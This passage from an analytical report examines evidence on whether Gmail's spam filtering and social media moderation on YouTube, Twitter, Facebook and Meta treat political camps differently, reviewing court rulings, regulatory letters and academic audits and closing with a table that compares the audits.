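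The FEC (2023) dismissed the complaint because it found that Google runs its spam filter for commercial reasons, to keep Gmail useful. An action taken for business reasons is not a contribution, even if a candidate benefits. The vote was 6–0 (FEC, *MUR #7991*). The commission did not decide whether the filter made more mistakes on Republican email. It was willing to assume the study was sound, and noted that Google's reply did not explain "with any specificity" why the parties fared so differently.

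The RNC sued Google in federal court in October 2022. It alleged that for several months that year, Gmail had sent its emails to spam for a short period around the end of each month, when campaigns raise the most money. Section 230, a federal law, protects online services that filter objectionable material in good faith. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2023) called it "a close case" but ruled that the RNC had not alleged enough facts to show bad faith.

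The RNC tried again with new allegations, quoted in the law professor Eric Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026). It said that the diversions stopped once it sued, although it then sent even more email, that it had aimed its emails at people who had recently engaged with them, and that its rate of spam reports was within Google's suggested limit. If true, this counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the filter reacts to surges in volume. It does not rule out others, such as changes in the RNC's list or in the filter that were unrelated to the lawsuit.

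In July 2024 the court rejected Google's Section 230 defence but still dismissed the case, because the alleged facts did not violate the California laws the RNC relied on. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on January 16, 2026, in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*. The judges reasoned that Google provides filtering as a service to Gmail users, and the RNC had not claimed to be one. They also worried that making Google liable to senders would discourage useful spam filtering. No court tested the evidence on whether the filter was biased, so the rulings are not a finding either way.

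### The test of donation links

In August 2025 the *New York Post* published a memo in which Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, said that Gmail was flagging emails with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, and sending many of them to spam. The conservative site Townhall reported that the firm had sent emails that were identical except for the donation link, and that the version linking to WinRed went to spam with a warning while the version linking to ActBlue, the Democratic platform, reached the inbox.

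This test used a better matched pair than Iqbal and colleagues could construct from emails that the campaigns had written themselves. A party consultant ran it, but Google's support staff confirmed the main point when they told the firm that their system treated WinRed links as suspicious. The test shows that the link changed the filter's decision, but not why, because the two links differ in more than party. Each platform's domain also has its own reputation, which depends on all the email that contains its links.

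Krebs on Security (2025), a cybersecurity news site, reported evidence that WinRed's worse reputation reflected more unsolicited email. Anti-spam companies run spamtraps, which are addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so any email they receive is unsolicited. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks found that WinRed emails hit its traps almost four times as often as ActBlue emails in the last week of July 2025. SURBL, which publishes a widely used blocklist of domains found in spam, saw the same pattern. Its chief executive, Raymond Dijkxhoorn, said the senders had probably bought their lists. He said that when he explained the likely causes to WinRed, it replied only, "You are interfering with U.S. elections."

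Spamtrap hits are useful evidence because, unlike users' spam reports, they don't depend on the recipients' political opinions. But the number of hits also depends on how much email each side sent. If WinRed's clients sent four times as much that week, their lists could have been just as clean as the Democrats'. To compare list quality, an auditor would have to divide the hits by the number of emails sent.

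Some conservatives also blame the senders. The commentator Erick Erickson wrote that Republican candidates he had never signed up to hear from were bombarding him with email, and attributed this to consultants who share lists. A Democratic consultant told Erickson that his own organisation does not share lists. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations* argues that even if the filters were responding to senders' behaviour, a few companies hold too much unaccountable power over political communication. Measuring error rates cannot settle that objection, because it concerns who should make filtering decisions.

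Many Republican campaigns use WinRed, so a filter that treats its domain as suspect penalises careful campaigns for the behaviour of careless ones. Google seems to have reconsidered this approach. According to Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, it stopped using a popular spam blocklist on September 15, 2025, and the *Post* says the list had been flagging emails improperly.

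Barrabi's article describes a study by two academics, Cameron Ellis (Iowa) and Lars Powell (Alabama), of how spam filtering affected Republican donations. Between June 30 and September 15, 2025, first-time donations through WinRed from people using Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo were 75% below normal. From February to April that year, when only Outlook was filtering heavily, first-time donations from Outlook users were 83% below normal. Ellis and Powell estimated that Republicans had lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million.

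That is about $820 for each missing donation, which is high for a first gift from an email, so the estimate presumably includes money the new donors would have given later. The result also depends on the baseline, because donations tend to fall sharply after a presidential election. A comparison with first-time donations through ActBlue in the same months would help to separate that decline from the effect of the filters. The study is better evidence against the theory that Google is hostile to Republicans, because the drop affected three competing services. A shared cause, such as the senders' behaviour or a common blocklist, fits that pattern better than one company's politics.

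### The FTC's letter and Google's reply

On August 28, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about the *Post*'s report (FTC, 2025). He said Google may be treating consumers unfairly or deceptively if its filters keep them from receiving political messages they expect or from donating as they see fit. His standard, whether people get the email they signed up for, is close to the one implied by the study of 2020. But he also referred to treating comparable messages differently "to achieve political objectives", which is a charge about intent that a test of links cannot prove.

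Google replied that its filters apply the same objective signals to all senders. Its spokeswoman gave examples to Axios' *Scoop*, including whether people mark an email as spam and whether an advertising agency sends a lot of email that people often report. But a filter that applies the same signals to everyone can still put more of one party's wanted email in spam if that party's campaigns share agencies with bad records.

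In March 2026 Inbox.GOP, a partisan Republican group, reported a "serious spam filter bias" against Republican fundraising email after reviewing more than 12,000 emails. According to Townhall (2026), its test accounts opened and clicked on email from both parties equally. This rules out the accounts' own behaviour as the cause, as Iqbal and colleagues had already done by leaving their accounts untouched, but it does not show how many real users had reported each sender.

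### Google's programme for verified political senders

Google first tried to settle the dispute in 2022 with a pilot programme that exempted political committees from its usual spam filter if they met security requirements. The FEC approved it that August. The RNC had not joined when it filed its lawsuit. Google ended the pilot within months.

In August 2026 Google announced a new version, which began on September 8, eight weeks before the midterm elections. It lets candidates, parties and political action committees register the domain they send from. According to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* (2026), senders must also authenticate their email, use an internet address they do not share with other senders, and keep their average spam report rate below 0.3% over 14 days. Those who reach the limit risk a seven-day suspension or permanent exclusion.

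The programme does not bypass Gmail's filters or guarantee a place in the inbox, according to *Gmail Verified Sender Program* (Cocito, 2026), a client guide from NGP VAN, which makes software for Democratic campaigns. The guide adds that Google will still take a sender's reputation into account. Press reports, by contrast, said that the programme lets campaigns bypass the filter. Since February 2024, Google's *Email sender guidelines* have set the same 0.3% limit for everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts. Campaigns in the programme gain a confirmed identity and perhaps more lenient treatment.

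The 0.3% limit on spam reports may be harder to meet inside the programme than outside it, because people mostly report emails that reach their inbox. Suppose a campaign sends a million emails and Gmail puts 700,000 in spam. If 600 of the 300,000 people who see the email report it, the rate is 0.2%. If the programme delivers the other 700,000 and 0.5% of those recipients report it, the total rises to 4,100 reports, or 0.41%, which breaks the limit. This could also explain how the RNC's rate of spam reports stayed within the limit while, as it alleged, Gmail was diverting its emails. Opponents could also abuse the rule, since 3,000 hostile subscribers could push the rate for a list of a million to 0.3%.

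Strategists disagreed about who would benefit. In *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), a *New York Times* article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called the programme a "VIP lane" that would flood users with unwanted email to placate Republicans. Other Democrats hoped to gain from it, because their party has generally been better at raising money online. The Republicans' House campaign committee welcomed it as a chance to fix the problem. The Republican strategist Amanda Elliott said her side might now find out whether its emails went to spam because of the party or because of "a subpar email program".

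There is little evidence so far on which it is. The programme has run through one election season, and no figures seem to have appeared on how many committees of each party joined, how many Google suspended, or how much of their email reached the inbox. Comparing members with non-members would mislead, because committees with clean lists are more likely to join. An auditor could learn more by tracking the same committees' email before and after September 8, using accounts that were subscribed throughout.

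## What audits of social media platforms have found

Social media platforms have no equivalent of an email spam folder, where outside auditors could read what the system caught, so auditors have mostly compared how often a platform acts against each camp and then asked whether differences in the camps' behaviour explain the gap. A few studies have judged whether particular decisions were mistakes, but they mostly grouped users by country or language, not by party.

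### Missing comments on YouTube

The YouTube data that illustrated independence and separation come from *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019). The researchers saved comments in January 2018 on videos that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had rated, and counted any comment missing in June as removed. They assigned each video the political leaning of its publisher's website, based on how often registered Democrats and Republicans shared the site on Twitter. This left 84,068 comments on 258 videos from 91 channels, of which about 2,700 had disappeared.

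By June, 4.20% of the comments under right-leaning videos were gone, compared with 2.35% under left-leaning ones. Right-leaning videos drew more swearing and more dislikes, and fact-checkers had more often rated them false. After the researchers matched comments on these factors and other proxies for rule-breaking, such as the channel's extremeness, the rates were 2.52% for right-leaning videos and 2.51% for left-leaning ones.

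Other differences remained after matching. Comments were about 50% more likely to disappear from videos on channels with a strongly partisan audience, and nearly three times as likely to disappear from false videos as from true ones. The sample had more false videos and more channels with strongly partisan audiences on the right than on the left.

Whether the matched result clears YouTube of bias depends on the controls. Swearing, which here includes slurs, is a reasonable control because YouTube's rules forbid hate speech and harassment. But the researchers picked their eight word categories because each predicted removal. The categories also include emoji, laughter such as "lol", American place names, and offices such as "mayor" and "attorney", and YouTube's rules don't forbid mentioning a mayor. Place names and offices were more common under right-leaning videos. If YouTube's classifier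 wrongly reacted to them, the researchers treated its mistakes as justified by matching on those words.

Extremeness and falsehood raise a similar problem, because they describe the channel and the video, while the comment underneath may be harmless. Under the method of Jung and colleagues, these variables would count only to the extent that they predicted real violations, and measuring that requires labelled comments.

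Jiang and colleagues reran the analysis under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Gap between left and right after matching |
|---|---|
| Commenters themselves deleted up to half of the missing comments | None |
| Fact-checkers were slightly too harsh on one side | None |
| Fact-checkers were much too harsh on the right | More removal on the right |
| Fact-checkers were much too harsh on the left | More removal on the left |
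| A different word list | None |
| A lower cut-off for "extreme" channels | 0.37 points, which the paper calls a leftward bias |
| No channels near the political centre | Varies, in both directions |

The researchers take the swings in both directions as a sign that the data do not support the charge of bias. But the swings also make the finding of no difference less certain, because with only 91 channels, leaving out a few can change the result. The published confidence interval for the gap, −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points, is probably too narrow because it treats matched comments as independent. The researchers dismiss the 0.37-point gap as having little practical effect, but it is about 15% of the usual removal rate.

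The snapshots do not show whether YouTube's software or staff, the video's owner, or the commenter removed a comment. The simulation spread commenters' deletions evenly over both sides, so it could not test whether uneven deletions would hide a gap in YouTube's own removals. For example, if YouTube removed 2.0% of comments under right-leaning videos and 1.5% under left-leaning ones, while the videos' owners deleted another 0.5% and 1.0% respectively, both totals would be 2.5% and the snapshots would not reveal YouTube's gap.

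The first snapshot also came late, almost two years after the paper's example video from early 2016, so it missed any comments that software had removed immediately. The study is therefore weak evidence about automatic removal.

Even identical removal rates would not establish equal error rates. A platform could wrongly remove more comments and miss more violations under right-leaning videos than under left-leaning ones, and still remove the same share of comments from both.

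### Suspended accounts on Twitter

Twitter's suspensions show a much larger gap. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), which defenders of the platforms cite, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues sampled 9,000 users from 100,000 who had posted election hashtags in October 2020. Half of the sample had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group (about 880 accounts) and 4.5% of the Biden group (about 200).

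According to the Oxford Internet Institute's account of the research, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024), eight professional fact-checkers rated the same 60 news sites as the balanced lay panel, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. Their ratings gave the same fourfold gap between the two groups in links to low-quality sites. The researchers found a similar association between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

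Mosleh and colleagues do not conclude that Twitter was fair. Twitter could have suspended more people from one camp because it enforced a neutral rule against misinformation and that camp shared more of it, or because it was hostile to that camp. The difference in suspension rates is not enough to tell which explanation is right. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended them more often.

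The difference in links does not settle the question in Twitter's favour either, because linking to an unreliable site is not usually a violation. The links are a proxy for whatever conduct did break the rules, which probably went beyond misinformation. The nine months included the aftermath of the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, when Twitter suspended many accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* summarises another study of the same election, which found that suspended users used more curse words and derogatory language and tended to share more right-leaning news.

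If Twitter wrongly suspended 1% of the compliant accounts in each group and caught the same share of rule-breakers in each, the Trump group would need about 5.3 times as many rule-breakers as the Biden group to produce these suspension rates. That is more than the fourfold difference in links.

The study measured suspension rates and had no reference labels for the suspensions, so it tests whether suspension is independent of political camp, not whether error rates differ. But the team had collected each user's data from the month before the election. A balanced panel could read a sample of those posts, from both suspended and unsuspended accounts, and judge which broke Twitter's rules at the time. The panel would miss later posts, including those that led to some of the suspensions.

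### Accounts that Twitter hid

In July 2018, after Vice News reported that Twitter was shadow banning prominent Republicans, the company denied the practice and blamed visibility problems on bugs. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan, 2020) tested that explanation in April 2020, using software that checked 2.5 million profiles for three restrictions: Twitter left the account out of search suggestions, left it out of search results, or replaced its tweets with a notice that they were unavailable.

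The researchers started with four groups of accounts and worked outwards to the people each account interacted with. They found restrictions on 2.34% of the profiles around randomly chosen users, 1.97% of those around suspected bots, 0.74% of those around celebrities and 0.50% of those around members of the French parliament.

Le Merrer and colleagues found that 45% of the accounts in one neighbourhood of 703 profiles were restricted, compared with about 2.3% expected if a bug had struck users at random. A user with a restricted contact was nearly four times as likely as others to be restricted too. They conclude that the bans look like local events rather than random faults.

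The clustering is good evidence against a random bug, but software faults need not be random. A classifier that misreads one community's slang would also restrict people in clusters, as would a fair rule against a ring of spammers. The researchers did not compare left with right. They say their method has no false positives, meaning that every account it flags really is less visible. Determining whether Twitter was wrong to hide an account would require reference labels.

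*An audit of Twitter’s shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021) looked for a political difference in which accounts Twitter restricted. The team submitted account names to shadowban.eu, a website that tests for restrictions. The audit covered four kinds, the mildest of which hides an account's replies behind a "show more replies" button. A later poster, *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?* (Jaidka, Churina and colleagues), describes the sample as 30 users from each of 1,607 counties, checked six times between June 2020 and June 2021. Twitter had restricted 6.2% of 41,092 accounts at least once.

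After adjusting for incivility, bot-like behaviour and the size of an account's network, the researchers found little sign that Twitter restricted right-wing accounts more. The strongest predictors were bot-like behaviour, which raised the risk of most restrictions, and a verified account, which lowered it. The regression table in the 2021 abstract includes a term for how much an account discusses politics, but not for which side it takes. Political accounts were more likely to have their replies hidden and less likely to disappear from search suggestions. In the journal version, *Silenced on social media* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2023), the researchers report that Twitter hid replies more often for accounts that tweeted about politics from either side.

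The 2021 paper's adjustment for incivility is puzzling. The text lists incivility among the predictors of a ban, but in the accompanying table, uncivil accounts were less likely to disappear from search or have their tweets hidden. If the measure of incivility came from a classifier that misreads one camp's language, adjusting for it could also distort the comparison.

Timing affected the results too. According to the poster, the hashtags #Pride and #BLM triggered restrictions in 2020 but not in 2021. An auditor who checked only once might have reported a bias against the left in June 2020 but found none a year later.

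These audits also predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2026) uses feeds collected after the purchase but before the company became X. Right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, probably because the algorithm rewarded their behavior, such as posting more agitating content. The study measures exposure rather than moderation mistakes, as does this year's TikTok audit, which found no gap in reach when it compared accounts. The Community Notes study by Renault and colleagues, which found a 2.3-fold gap in helpful notes, measures what users flag on posts that X has left up.

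### Two studies that judged the decisions

Facebook requires advertisers to declare ads about elections, politics or social issues and to say who paid for them. It takes down undeclared political ads that it finds already running. A false positive here is a non-political ad that Facebook takes down as an undeclared political ad.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, could count both false positives and false negatives because Facebook's public Ad Library shows every running ad, including those Facebook's system has not flagged. Between July 2020 and February 2021 they collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 advertisers, and checked the ads again after 14 days. Facebook had marked 72,678 of them as undeclared political ads.

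Three of the researchers used Facebook's written definition to label a random sample of 300 ads from American advertisers that had been marked as political. They judged 65 to be political and 166 (55%) not to be, and could not agree on the other 69. Many of the wrongly marked ads were for ordinary commercial products, and one seems to have been marked because the shop was called Mayors. The paper estimates precision at 45%, counting all the disputed ads as correct detections. If they were all mistakes, precision would be 22%.

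Facebook itself had reversed only 1,413 takedowns, about 1.2% of the total. Agarwal and colleagues propose using reversals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. Here that minimum would have been correct but far too low to be informative, because it would have included only about one in fifty of the mistakes that the labelled sample implies.

The researchers counted missed violations without judging the ads' content. Facebook's policy covers every ad by a candidate, party or political committee, so they identified these advertisers and counted the ads that the advertisers had not declared and Facebook had not detected.

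| Ads by political advertisers | United States | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared, and Facebook detected them | 416 | 6,010 |
| Undeclared, and Facebook missed them | 10,940 | 116,963 |
| Missed, as a share of all their political ads | 0.96% | 4.5% |
| Missed, as a share of undeclared ads | 96% | 95% |

The paper reports the smaller percentages as false negative rates. For pages that list themselves in a political category, this rate was 0.85% in the United States and between 30% and 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. But most of the ads counted in the denominator had been declared political by the advertisers themselves, so Facebook had nothing to detect. Facebook missed about 19 in 20 of the political ads that advertisers had not declared, in the United States as elsewhere.

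Le Pochat and colleagues give no false positive rate because they do not know how many ads Facebook carried in total, but their sample allows a rough estimate. If 55% of all marked ads were mistakes, Facebook wrongly took down about 40,000 of some 29.6 million non-political ads, or 0.14%. The true rate is probably lower, since the sample includes only advertisers with at least one political ad on record, and some of them have one only because Facebook had misjudged them before. The sample also leaves out ads that Facebook rejected before they ran.

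The researchers broke down the results by country and type of advertiser, but not by party. American candidates and party committees have known affiliations, so an auditor could sort many of the 10,940 missed ads into Republican and Democratic. The comparison would still need care, because one party's campaigns may declare their ads more diligently.

For the second study, *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked users what platforms had removed. Haimson, the lead researcher, describes the study as a response to complaints in the news from transgender users, Black users and conservatives. All three groups reported more removals of posts and accounts than other respondents did, but the content differed. Conservatives often described offensive posts, misinformation or hate speech, which the sites' guidelines forbid. Transgender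 respondents often described posts that a site had removed as adult content although they followed its rules, and Black respondents described posts about racism or racial justice.

On this evidence, platforms removed conservatives' posts more often but were more often right to do so. The hypothetical camp with three times as many violations likewise had a higher removal rate and higher precision, even though error rates were equal. The evidence is weak, though, because respondents chose what to report and how to describe it, and the researchers judged those descriptions without ever seeing the sites' decisions. Raters' politics also affect whether they judge a post to be misinformation or hate speech. And since respondents described only what had been removed, the survey can't be used to calculate a false positive or false negative rate for any group.

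### Evidence from inside Meta

In September 2021 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that an independent body examine whether the company had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to study its conduct during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta (2022) presented the findings in September 2022. In a progress report, Meta (2025) says it had asked for a rapid exercise rather than a full human rights assessment so that the work could start quickly.

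BSR could talk to Meta's staff and read internal records, which no outside auditor of posts has been able to do. SMEX, a digital rights group, quotes BSR's finding that Meta's proactive detection rates for potentially violating content were "significantly higher" in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. A contractor's employee had also put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags because an armed group has a name similar to that of Al-Aqsa, the mosque in Jerusalem where some of the clashes took place.

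The Intercept (2022) quotes other passages about how the errors arose. Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. When it wrongly removed a post, the author received a strike, which reduced the visibility of their other posts. A single false positive could therefore demote many compliant posts, and an audit that counted only removals would miss them.

BSR found no intentional bias but several instances of unintentional bias. The missing Hebrew classifier could produce such bias, because a platform with a classifier in only one language will tend to wrongly remove more content in that language and miss more violations in the other. SMEX says the review found both errors, with too much enforcement against Palestinian speech and too little against incitement.

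Comparing detection rates does not directly compare error rates. The Arabic rate may have been higher because more Arabic posts broke the rules or because the Arabic classifier flagged more compliant posts, or the Hebrew rate may have been low because Meta had no Hebrew classifier. The two languages are also imperfect proxies for political camps. Still, internal records helped BSR trace a gap to causes that Meta could fix, which none of the outside audits could do.

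Meta's regular reports provide error figures on a much larger scale. For the first quarter of 2025, when it loosened its moderation policy, Meta reported about half as many mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter. The share of removals that were mistakes has probably fallen too, from the one or two in ten that Meta estimated for December 2024 to 8% or 9% in the first half of 2026, although the earlier estimate is too vague to show by how much. Removing only the clearest cases would produce both improvements, but it would also miss more violations. Meta reported that, in the first quarter of 2025, the share of Facebook views that went to bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the share that went to violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. These increases are consistent with a higher threshold for removal, but people may also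 have posted more such material.

The ad audit found that Meta's enforcement of one narrow political rule had a precision of 45% at best, while the company's overall precision is now above 90%. The two figures are years apart and concern different systems, but overall precision can easily be high even when precision on one rule is that low. Meta also does not break its figures down by users' party.

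### The audits compared

| Platform | Source | Years | Access | Camps | Reference label | Rate measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Jiang and colleagues | 2018 | Two snapshots of public comments | Left- and right-leaning channels | None | Removal rate | 2.35% left, 4.20% right; equal after matching |
| Twitter | Mosleh and colleagues | 2020–21 | Public posts and account status | Users of Biden and Trump hashtags | None for suspensions | Suspension rate | 4.5% Biden, 19.6% Trump |
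| Twitter | Le Merrer and colleagues | 2020 | Automated visibility checks | No left–right comparison | None | Share of accounts restricted | 0.50% to 2.34%, in clusters |
| Twitter | Jaidka and colleagues | 2020–21 | Third-party visibility checks | Left and right | None | Share of accounts restricted | 6.2% at least once; little sign of more on the right |
| Facebook ads | Le Pochat and colleagues | 2020–21 | Public Ad Library | Countries, not parties | Three researchers; type of advertiser | Precision and false negative rate | 55% of US detections wrong; 0.85% of US political pages' ads missed, up to 45% elsewhere |
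| Facebook and Instagram | BSR | 2021 | Internal records and staff | Arabic and Hebrew | None for detection rates | Proactive detection rate | Higher in Arabic |
| Several | Haimson and colleagues | Published 2021 | Survey of users | Conservative, transgender and Black users | Researchers' reading of users' descriptions | Reported removals | More in all three groups; conservatives' more often justified |
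| Facebook and Instagram | Meta's own reports | 2024–26 | Internal | None | Meta's reviewers | Precision | 80–90% in late 2024, 91–92% in mid-2026 |
| X | Renault and colleagues | 2023–24 | Public Community Notes | Republicans and Democrats | Agreement among diverse raters | Number of helpful notes | 2.3 times as many on Republicans' posts |
| TikTok | Ibrahim and Girmay | 2026 | Public play counts | Opposing sides on Trump and on Israel and Palestine | None | Plays per follower | No gap between accounts, but a small sample |
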